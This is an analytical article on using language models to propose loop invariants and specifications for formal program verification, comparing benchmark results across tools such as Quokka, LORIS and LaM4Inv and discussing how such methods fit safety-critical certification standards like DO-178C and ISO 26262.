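In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?*, Pei, Bieber and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict invariants from a program's text, without running it. They did not use a verifier to judge the answers. The models did best when they worked through the program and predicted invariants one after another. The paper describes the quality of the predicted invariants as comparable to that of a dynamic analysis tool given five recorded runs.

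The evaluation judged correctness against the output of Daikon, the tool that guesses invariants from test runs. This measures how well a model imitates Daikon, but not whether its invariants are true. A model would have gained credit for repeating a false report, such as Daikon's claim that an array's length lies between 7 and 13. Similarly, according to a University of Washington course page, if Daikon reports that all arguments to a procedure are positive, this may be a real requirement, or it may only mean that the tests included no negative values.

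The method can also reject correct answers. Daikon reports only a limited range of properties, so a model may find a true invariant that Daikon doesn't report. Wei and colleagues add that a direct comparison treats `a > 0` and `a >= 1` as different, although they mean the same thing for whole numbers. The score may therefore be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. A verifier avoids both problems because it checks the invariant against the program.

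### Nine models on the same programs

Wei and colleagues tested Quokka on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, with one invariant per program from each of nine models. They counted an invariant as verified if UAutomizer proved it within 1.2 times the time it took to solve the program alone.

| Model | Verified invariants | Programs added in 60 s | Programs added in 500 s | Average time, 500 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
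| Llama 3.1 8B | 342 | 5 | 0 | 310 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 | 268 s |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 | 229 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 | 222 s |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 | 198 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 | 156 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 | 119 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 | 114 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 | 105 s |

With a limit of 500 seconds per program, Quokka solved 710 programs using GPT-5.2. UAutomizer alone could solve all but one of those within the same limit, so someone who already runs it for that long would solve only one more program by adding GPT-5.2.

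Wei and colleagues' choice of programs probably explains much of the drop from 21 added programs to 1. They wanted to measure speed, so they concentrated on programs that UAutomizer can solve within the limit, which leaves few for a model to add. They take the drop as a sign that models struggle with the hardest cases, but on Lemur's harder benchmark, Quokka added 24 of the 47 programs.

The number of verified invariants is a poor guide to the number of added programs. GPT-5.1 had 144 more verified invariants than o3 but added two fewer programs within 60 seconds. The difference of two could be chance, but if most of the 144 extra invariants had been useful, GPT-5.1 should have added clearly more programs than o3.

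The average times make sense only if each unsolved program counts as the full 500 seconds. Without the unsolved programs, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 both average between 18 and 19 seconds, so GPT-5.2's overall average is much lower almost entirely because it left fewer programs unsolved.

The scores also depend on the verifier. When Wei and colleagues replaced UAutomizer with ESBMC, GPT-5.2's verified invariants fell from 710 to 455, but the number of programs the model added within 60 seconds rose from 21 to 30. ESBMC is weaker than UAutomizer on SV-COMP programs, so it proves fewer candidate invariants and leaves more programs for a model to add.

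### Why correct candidates often didn't help

Wei and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 timeouts from the three best models at the time, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. These timeouts show why so many candidates failed to speed up the verifier.

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The candidate was wrong | 7 |
| It repeated the target | 19 |
| It nearly repeated the target | 4 |
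| It was true but trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| It was strong, but the verifier still ran out of time | 5 |
| It was true, but the target itself was false | 6 |

In 32 of the 50 cases, the candidate was true but did little or nothing to help the verifier prove the target. For example, one target was `y*y - 2*x + y == 0`, and the model proposed `x == y*(y+1)/2`. This is the same equation solved for `x`, so proving it is no easier than proving the target.

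The six false targets affect the score differently, because no invariant can prove a false statement. Even a perfect model could not have produced a proof for these programs.

Wei and colleagues also sorted all the failures of these three models by the verifier's result. GPT-5.2 had 546 failures, which suggests that its candidate saved no time on well over half of the 866 programs. UAutomizer refuted the candidate in only 56 of these cases, and the rest timed out. A study that counted only correct invariants would miss most of these failures.

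### Three totals that look comparable

Other tools have higher reported success rates than Quokka. The table shows the main results for LORIS, LimICE and VerIbmc, all with a 600-second limit per program.

| | LORIS | LimICE | VerIbmc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 445 of 460 (97%) | 349 of 367 (95%) | 431 of 499 (86%) |
| Test set | Single-loop C programs from several public sets | 313 older problems, with corrections, and 54 new ones | Five public sets, including 154 SV-COMP programs |
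| Model | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Counting rule | Solved in at least one of five runs (93.1% of runs succeeded) | Solved within the limit | Best of three runs |
| Integers | Unlimited | Probably unlimited | Machine integers for 417, unlimited for 14 |

VerIbmc's 431 successes comprise 346 of the 366 programs in four older sets (95%) and 85 of the 154 SV-COMP programs (55%). These totals still include the 21 programs that always overflow. LORIS can read only 43 of the 154 SV-COMP programs, so these results don't show that LORIS is the best of the three and VerIbmc the worst.

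LimICE's total also mixes easy and hard problems. Fan and colleagues report that it solved 312 of the 313 older problems but only 37 of the 54 new ones. The total is also a poor measure of the model by itself, since DeepSeek V3.2 solved 195 of the 367 without the rest of the tool.

Pirzada and colleagues compared several tools on the four older sets. Clause2Inv solved 356 programs, LORIS 351, VerIbmc 346 and LaM4Inv 338. This is closer to a fair comparison, but they took the other tools' results from earlier papers, so the models and counting rules still differ. They also warn against relying on differences of fewer than ten programs between their own strategies, and the gaps between neighbouring tools are also below ten.

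### One tool, six results

The results for LaM4Inv, the tool that filters a model's clauses with bounded model checking, show how much a score depends on the test.

| Who ran the test | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv's makers | Their own 316 | 309 solved |
| Wei and colleagues | The same 316 | 299 solved |
| Li and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 | 460 | 414 solved at least once, 84.6% on average |
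| Fan and colleagues, with DeepSeek V3.2 | 367 | 292 solved |
| Pirzada and colleagues | 43 from SV-COMP | 30 solved |
| Wei and colleagues | Quokka's 866 | 1 added in 60 seconds, none in 500 |

Wei and colleagues attribute the last result to LaM4Inv needing hand-prepared input and having been built for programs unlike theirs. According to Pirzada and colleagues, its front end accepts only programs with one loop and simple integer variables. LaM4Inv averaged 498 of the 500 seconds allowed on Quokka's set, so it must have solved hardly any of the programs. This probably reflects the input problem more than the quality of its invariants.

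Scores also depend on what is counted. Wei and colleagues ran UAutomizer alone on LaM4Inv's 316 programs, and it solved 299 of them in ten seconds. Even a perfect tool could therefore have added only 17 programs to UAutomizer's total. LaM4Inv's 98% and its near-zero score on Quokka's benchmark measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

The same is true of Loopy's 398 successes on 469 programs. UAutomizer on its own solved 372 of the 469 in ten seconds and 413 in ten minutes.

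Tools also tend to do better on test sets that their makers chose. Wei and colleagues found that Lemur solved 19 of the 47 programs (40%) in its own benchmark within ten minutes. They then drew 50 other programs at random from those that UAutomizer could not solve in that time. Lemur solved 12 of these (24%), so it still clearly adds something.

### Small programs

The test programs average 18 lines for LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, 20 for Lemur, 25 for Loopy and 52 for Quokka. Many of the smaller test sets share programs. For example, the test sets for LaM4Inv, LORIS, LimICE and VerIbmc all include the 133 problems of Code2Inv, so good results from all four are partly results on the same problems.

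Some of these problems no longer distinguish good tools from average ones. Fan and colleagues found that a decision-tree learner with no language model solved 128 of the 133 problems, taking less than a second on average.

VerIbmc's results on SV-COMP show how it performs on more varied programs. The 43 programs that every tool could read have one loop and simple variables. Many of the other 111 have several loops, arrays or pointers.

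| Tool | 43 simple programs | Other 111 programs |
|---|---|---|
| VerIbmc | 36 | 49 |
| CPAchecker | 19 | 57 |
| ESBMC alone | 5 | 38 |

VerIbmc solved many more of the 43 simple programs than CPAchecker, which uses no language model, but fewer of the remaining programs. The model still helped on those, where VerIbmc solved 11 more than ESBMC, the verifier it is built on. A study of only the simple programs would not have shown CPAchecker's advantage on the rest.

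### Programs the models may have seen

Most of these test programs are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Pirzada and colleagues consider this likely for all five of their test sets but did not try to measure its effect.

Wei and colleagues are less worried about their own set. They argue that SV-COMP does not publish correct invariants, so a model that had seen a program would not have seen correct invariants for it. This can't be true for every program, since the 106 programs that Jansen and colleagues took from the competition came with human-written invariants.

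Memorization can't produce a false proof, but it could make a tool perform better on public examples than on a company's private code.

In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) looked for signs of this in Dafny programs. They damaged correct invariants, for instance by changing `<=` to `<`, and recorded Dafny's error messages. They then trained small models to restore the originals and to write invariants that had been removed completely. On 472 programs from the public collection DafnyBench, the training raised the first-attempt success rate of Gemma-4-E4B from 8.1% to 50.8%, and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%. King and Koutavas excluded programs that Dafny can prove without loop invariants, so every success required one.

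They argue that memorisation is unlikely because the models scored low before training. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because Gemma's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7% without extra training when it could reason before answering, so the lower score understated what it could already do. They also compared the training and test programs and found no close matches. The most similar pair scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it unlikely that the models simply copied from the new training data.

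LimICE's success rate fell from nearly 100% on the older problems to 69% on the new ones. The decision-tree learner mentioned above has no training data to memorise, yet its success rate fell even further, from 80% to 22%, so the new problems must be harder. Memorisation of the older problems may also have contributed to LimICE's drop, but these figures can't show how much.

### Variation between runs

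Because a model's answers vary, a single run may be lucky or unlucky. If a tool has a chance `p` of solving a program in one run, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent runs is

`1 - (1 - p)^5`.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability `p`, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67% for `p = 0.2` and 97% for `p = 0.5`. A program that the tool fails on 80% of the time will therefore usually count as solved.

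In the tests of LORIS by Li and colleagues, the gap between the two measures depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 97% of the programs at least once and succeeded in 93% of runs. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 94% and 82%. The share of successful runs is the better guide for someone who plans to run the tool once, but the higher figure is useful to someone who can run it five times, since the verifier will reject the bad attempts.

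VerIbmc's best-of-three rule instead takes the total from the best run, so a program solved only in another run doesn't count. With GPT-OSS-120B the choice of run hardly matters, because the three totals differed by at most 3. With Llama 3.1 the totals were 342, 332 and 334, so the published figure of 342 is 6 above the average.

Wei and colleagues' small gain from fine-tuning barely stands out from this variation. Over three random seeds, the number of programs solved within 60 seconds rose from 400 to 413, with a margin of about 6 on each figure, so the ranges nearly overlap.

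King and Koutavas tested the differences between their models more formally, using McNemar's test. It uses only the programs on which one model succeeded and the other failed, and checks whether one model succeeded on more of these than chance would explain. In one comparison, a change to the training settings raised the success rate from 48.1% to 50.8%, or by about 13 programs, which was not significant. An increase from 36.7% to 43.0%, or about 30 programs, was significant. The test accounts for variation between programs but not between training runs. King and Koutavas trained each model once, and a second run might have given a different result.

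McNemar's test needs the result for each program, so published totals alone are not enough. Rerunning an old experiment may also be impossible. King and Koutavas note that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in 2026, so no one can now reproduce the early results that used it.

### Newer models and harder problems

The newest large model in these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Jiang used in HornCraft. HornCraft solved 228 of its 260 test problems. The solver Spacer could not finish any of the 260 alone, so all 228 count as added problems.

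Such a set has its own bias. Jiang began with 284 problems that Spacer had failed to solve in a competition, then removed the 20 that a newer version of Spacer solved. Without this check, HornCraft might have been credited for problems that the newer version could also solve.

Another solver, LoAT, had already solved many of the problems that were beyond Spacer. In the competition, it left only 52 of the 202 problems in the simpler of the two categories unsolved. HornCraft solved 186 of the 202, including 45 of those 52. Those 45 are better evidence than the full 186 that a language model adds something new.

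The competition had no known answer for 40 of the 260 problems, and HornCraft settled 26 of those. It also found an error in a problem that the competition had labelled safe based on one solver's result, and its proof passed a second check. These results can't come from memorizing the competition's published answers. However, Jiang points out that they come from single runs, so the exact totals might change if someone repeated the experiment.

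HornCraft's problems are hard, but they are sets of logical rules about integers, and many are very short. The example that takes 1,000 passes to reach an error fits in seven lines of C. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their test problems are simpler than real programs. Pirzada and colleagues list what their tests leave out, including memory that a program allocates as it runs, floating-point numbers, and several threads running at once. In all of these C test sets, someone has already written down the property to prove.

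## Use in safety-critical software

Wrong answers in these tests had no practical consequences. A company that makes brakes or flight controls must work out from a safety requirement which property to prove, and then convince an outside assessor that the software meets the requirement. If a language model supplied the loop invariants, the assessor will want to know what happens when the model is wrong.

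### What the standards require of a tool

Three standards cover much of this software: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Quokka group) explain that each standard classifies software by how critical it is and requires structured, traceable evidence that the software meets its safety requirements. Each also has rules for software tools, and these rules depend mainly on what an undetected tool error could cause.

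Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is a documented demonstration that the tool does its job. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool at five levels of rigour. For the most critical flight software, the levels are:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level |
|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1, the strictest |
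| Miss an error, when the tool's result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 |

The table does not cover a model that only proposes invariants, because the verifier checks every proposal. The verifier belongs in the second or third row. A model that writes the flight code belongs in the first row, unless the developers verify all of that code by other means.

Under DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, developers can use a proof in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must also still run some tests on the real hardware. These conditions do not depend on where an invariant came from.

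IEC 61508 sorts tools in a similar way. Class T2 covers tools that can miss a defect but can't create one, such as a verifier. Class T3 covers tools that contribute to the running program, such as a compiler. For both classes, developers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail. For T3 they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation. A model that writes program code would be in T3, but it is hard to see what documentation its answers could conform to.

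### Working through ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sets out this reasoning in the most detail. For each use of a tool, an engineer assigns two ratings:

- **Tool impact** is TI1 if a malfunction can neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.
- **Tool error detection** is TD1 if there is high confidence that the project will prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is low.

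The two ratings determine a tool confidence level. TI1 always gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. With TI2, the ratings TD1, TD2 and TD3 give TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively, and a higher TCL requires more qualification work. The standard doesn't cover language models, so the ratings below reflect one reasonable way to apply it, and an assessor might disagree with them.

| Tool and use | Impact | Detection | Level |
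|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a formula, and the verifier must prove it | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| The verifier's proof replaces tests | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| The verifier's proof supplements the usual tests | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| The model writes the specification, and nobody reviews it | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

In the first row, the verifier tests every candidate and would reject a false one, which justifies TD1 provided that the model can only propose formulas. If the model can also edit the program or add an assumption statement, the verifier may accept a wrong answer.

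A bug in the verifier could make it report a proof of something false. If the team dropped its tests because it had a proof, probably nothing later in the project will reveal the mistake. Keeping the tests may help catch it, but the error might occur for only one value of `m` in two billion. A second verifier with a different solver could justify a better rating, provided the two don't share the bug.

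The model's rating therefore depends on the verifier's. The engineer doesn't need to qualify the model, but only if the verifier can be trusted to catch its mistakes.

ISO 26262 gives four methods for qualifying a tool at TCL2 or TCL3: showing that earlier use was successful, evaluating the tool's development process, validating the tool with tests, or using a tool developed to a safety standard. For the most critical software, it recommends the last two most strongly. A team can validate a fixed version of a verifier, but a language model would be far harder to validate because its answers vary between runs and its maker may replace it within a year. A set-up that keeps the model at TCL1 avoids the need to qualify it.

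### What an engineer may claim

Suppose the program with `a`, `j` and `m` belongs to a car's controller, with 32-bit integers and the stronger precondition from the section on hidden errors. The engineer could claim the following:

> For every `m` from 1 to 2,147,483,646, the loop ends with `a` between `-m` and `m`. Frama-C proved this for the attached source code and specification, using the attached invariants, solver versions and settings, under the listed assumptions.

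The model isn't part of the claim. A project may want to record which model it used, but this doesn't affect how well the claim is supported. By contrast, the claim that "a leading model checked the loop and found no error" would be worth little, because the assessor couldn't repeat the check or tell what it had ruled out.

The assessor relies mainly on the attachments, which need to include the exact source code, the accepted invariants, the result for each verification condition, a reason for each remaining assumption, and the answers to the audit list above. They should also record the solver settings, because a proof that succeeds with one solver can time out with another.

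Storing the invariants also lets anyone repeat the proof without calling the model. This matters because aircraft stay in service for decades, while the makers of language models withdraw old versions after a few years.

Changing the code is harder because an edit to the loop can break an invariant, and someone must then find a new one before the proof works again. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes how the team behind seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, had to structure its proofs to make them easier to realign after changes. The team called this proof engineering. Langley, a software engineer, thinks that models may make it much less of a worry, since they can redo the proofs.

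### When the model also writes the specification

Suppose `a` is the position of a valve, in steps from its centre, and the safety requirement is that the valve must never end up more than 10 steps from the centre. An engineer asks a model for a formal specification. The model reads the code and writes `-m <= a <= m`, and the verifier proves it. With `m = 50`, the valve can end up 50 steps from its centre. The specification lacks the condition `m <= 10`, which comes from the requirement and appears nowhere in the code.

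A verifier checks a program against its specification. If one model wrote both, or derived one from the other, both can contain the same misunderstanding and still agree. The proof is then not an independent check on the model, so the argument for TD1 fails.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give examples of how this goes wrong. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services and so benefits if specifications are hard to write, but readers can check the examples. In one, a model had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if `3^x = 5`, then `3^(x+2) = 51`. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model declared `x` to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies `3^x = 5`, so the Lean theorem is vacuously true and easy to prove.

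A language model can also misdescribe the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to describe the data store etcd in TLA+, a language for specifying distributed systems. Etcd uses Raft, a published protocol that lets several computers agree on shared data. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, and its answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The task was part of a benchmark in which descriptions by the leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

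Asking another model to review the specification helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which models judging Verus specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. For a safety case, a person who knows the requirement should therefore review the specification. For the valve, trying a position of 50 would show that something is missing.

Engineers can let the model write the loop invariants, because the verifier checks them, but a person has to write the specification or at least review it.

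### Rule-based annotations compared with models

Some annotations don't need a language model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compared five ways to annotate C programs for Frama-C. Two follow fixed rules. A Python script matches patterns in the code, and RTE, a Frama-C plugin, adds checks against runtime errors such as division by zero. The other three are language models, each given one attempt per program and no feedback. The models could write preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants.

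The comparison started with 355 programs. Frama-C then tried to prove each set of annotations with four different solvers.

| Source of the annotations | Runs per solver | Average share of conditions proved |
|---|---|---|
| One rule-based method | 111 to 115 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 145 to 149 | 94% to 95% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 132 to 134 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 173 to 177 | 81% to 82% |
| The other rule-based method | 203 to 207 | 72% to 73% |

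Beg and colleagues conclude that rule-based methods are more reliable than language models. Their results support this for one of the two rule-based methods, but the other did worse than every model. It is unclear which method did better, because the paper's summary lists the 99% result under RTE, while its detailed results list the matching numbers of runs under the Python script.

The method with the highest score, 99%, has results for about a third of the 355 programs, while the method with the lowest, 72%, has results for more than half. If the missing programs counted as zero, the 99% would fall to 32% and the 72% to 42%, which would be the highest of the five methods. Counting them as zero would be unfair if those programs had nothing to prove, so the ranking depends on why they are missing.

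A method can also score higher by writing easier annotations, because each method is judged on conditions it wrote itself. A postcondition that is always true would score 100%. Beg and colleagues acknowledge this and found that some of the models' annotations were trivial. The rules mostly target simple safety properties, while the models also produced annotations meant to describe what each function computes, which is harder to prove.

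Nor do fixed rules protect against a specification that repeats the code's mistakes. When the script finds an `if` with a `return` in each branch, it turns the branches into postconditions. Consider a function that should return the larger of two numbers but has its comparison reversed:

```
int larger(int x, int y) {
    if (x < y) return x;
    else       return y;
}
```

The script's rule produces the postcondition that the result is `x` when `x < y` and `y` otherwise. Frama-C proves this immediately, even though the function wrongly returns the smaller number. So the script's annotations can raise the score without giving an assessor any evidence that the function is correct.

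With GPT-5.2's annotations, the solver Alt-Ergo timed out 272 times, while the other three solvers timed out 8, 10 and 20 times. If a team preparing a certification file had qualified only a set-up with Alt-Ergo, it might blame the model for failures that another solver would have avoided.

For safety-critical C code, it makes sense to generate the checks for runtime errors with fixed rules, since this takes no creativity, and to use a model for the loop invariants that prove those checks. VerIbmc similarly tries mechanical guesses before it uses the model.

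### Larger and more realistic cases

Most evidence from industrial-style C code is thin. ARSPG, the tool that combines symbolic execution with a model, can summarise functions from aerospace software, but its perfect score came from 80 selected programs. Beg and colleagues describe VeCoGen, which has a model write C code from a formal specification and revise the code until the verifier accepts it. This suits certification because the model doesn't write the specification. VeCoGen solved 13 of 15 problems, but they came from Codeforces, a programming contest site, not from vehicle or aircraft software.

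FORGE, the pipeline that Wei, Zhu and colleagues built, is closer to a real certification project, though it works with Java. It proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers write numbered requirements, and a model generates Java code from them.
2. Fixed transformations extract a formal model from the code and translate it for three verifiers.
3. Dafny checks individual functions against their contracts, FDR4 checks the behaviour of the whole controller, and Isabelle checks that certain facts about its state always hold.
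4. If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into a correction prompt, and the language model revises the code.

The team tested FORGE on three published robot designs: a small ground robot with 23 requirements, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle with 51, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks with 81. The code ranged from about 220 to 618 lines. All 15 FORGE runs, five per design, produced fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. When FORGE gave the model only compiler errors and not the verifiers' results, every run failed verification, so FORGE's success depended on the verifiers' feedback and not just on the extra attempts.

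FORGE also links every requirement to the code and proofs that address it. Assessors need this kind of record, which loop invariant tools rarely produce.

However, the proofs also depend on the software that extracts a formal model from the Java code. The verifiers examine only that model, so an error in the extraction could produce a valid proof about the wrong program. The extraction software would need its own rating under ISO 26262. The developers never have to read the formal models, which makes FORGE easier to use but leaves fewer people who might notice such an error. Wei, Zhu and colleagues call their results a step toward certification, which seems right. The controllers are also built around a few operating modes, so they provide little evidence about difficult loops.

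Even a mature verifier may not be ready for safety-critical use. Dantas and colleagues list compliance with safety standards among the open challenges for ESBMC, although it began as a tool for embedded C and has won 43 awards in verification and testing competitions. They also report that the defence company Lockheed Martin has deployed it. They disclose that one of them leads ESBMC's development and co-founded a company that commercialises it, so their acknowledgement of a gap is more informative than their praise.

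Competition awards show that a verifier performs well on a shared set of programs, but qualification covers a particular version in a particular project, including its settings and known faults. ESBMC, for example, supports six solvers and can select one based on the kind of formula. This helps in a competition, but a certification team would probably fix one solver or collect evidence for each one that ESBMC might use.

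### Proofs about machine code

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest project so far, in which the company and the verification start-up Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For comparison, Langley cites the seL4 team's finding that its engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel.

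OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, looks for crashes in these open-source libraries by fuzzing, which tries some of the possible inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. For 239 of these entry points, Claude had to prove that no input under 64 megabytes leads to a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepted them.

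Despite the size limit, these proofs very likely use loop invariants rather than running each loop a fixed number of times, as bounded model checking does. A loop that reads a 64-megabyte input one byte at a time makes more than 60 million passes. A proof can't practically treat each pass separately, so it needs induction, and therefore an invariant. In Rocq the invariant may appear as an induction hypothesis about the machine's registers and memory, without the label "loop invariant". The size limit more likely serves to keep the input within the fixed amount of memory that the proofs assume.

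The choice of property avoids much of the specification problem. "The program exits normally" means nearly the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests already contained the assertions, so Claude had little room to pick a convenient goal. But the property is weak, because an image decoder that output a black rectangle for every photograph would satisfy it.

The guarantee has other limits that an assessor would notice. It covers only the chosen entry points, about two per library on average. It assumes a single thread, a RISC-V processor and a particular model of how Linux behaves. Compiling the same library for another kind of processor produces different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover. Claude also patched some bugs, and a proof about a patched library doesn't apply to unpatched copies already in use. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for the targets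 that needed no changes and has invited others to verify the work.

Working with machine code has a clear advantage for certification. A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and compilers have bugs. At DO-178C's highest level, developers must also account for any machine code that they can't trace back to the source, and a proof about the compiled program makes that much easier.

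Google DeepMind went further with the specification a few weeks later. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. They proved properties such as forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

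The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, too many for anyone to read. People only need to review the part they have to trust, which is about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of how the processor works. That is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in those lines could undermine the result.

### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so getting a false proof past it is nearly impossible. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. Langley similarly argues that once the statement is right, it matters in theory only that a proof exists. In practice, the proof must also be small enough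 for the checker to process.

This argument is convincing for loop invariants because an invariant is part of the proof, not the claim. Once the verifier has accepted the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, the statement about the final value of `a` remains true even if someone deletes the invariant from the file. The argument is somewhat weaker for Frama-C or UAutomizer than for Rocq or Lean, because only Rocq and Lean have a small kernel to check their results.

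Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that proofs need no outside review but worries about the rest of a verification claim. The reputations of the researchers who spent years verifying seL4 or the C compiler CompCert depended on having proved something worthwhile. Other experts reviewed and built on their work, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold, far beyond what those experts could examine. He wants people to stop using the phrase without stating which properties they proved and what they had to trust.

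Kleppmann and Keles mostly disagree about what to emphasise. Kleppmann is right that a proof checker will reject a wrong proof, but it will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, as Keles points out. Safety-critical projects have some protection against proving the wrong statement because their standards already require people to review requirements and trace them through to the code. A start-up that advertises its software as formally verified doesn't have to meet those requirements.

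That protection depends on people having enough time. If a model can produce a thousand proved specifications in the time an engineer needs to read ten, someone will be tempted to skim. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research that tries to address this. A team first signs off on what the software should do. An agent then writes the code with a proof for Verus to check, and reviewers read a short receipt instead of every line. This puts human attention in the right place, but the prototype is for ordinary software, and a receipt would need much more detail to satisfy an assessor.

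### The missing evidence

None of the studies discussed here describes a certified product whose proof used invariants from a language model. None covers a railway system or a program in SPARK, a version of Ada with its own verifier that avionics and railway companies already use. There are also no field data, such as failure rates for software verified this way compared with conventionally tested software. Such data will take years to collect because serious failures of critical software are rare.

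Researchers could test Keles's worry much sooner by giving experienced reviewers a set of specifications with planted mistakes, such as the missing `m <= 10` for the valve, and attaching a valid machine-checked proof to half of them. If reviewers found fewer mistakes when a proof was attached, easily produced proofs, even correct ones, would be making specifications less safe.
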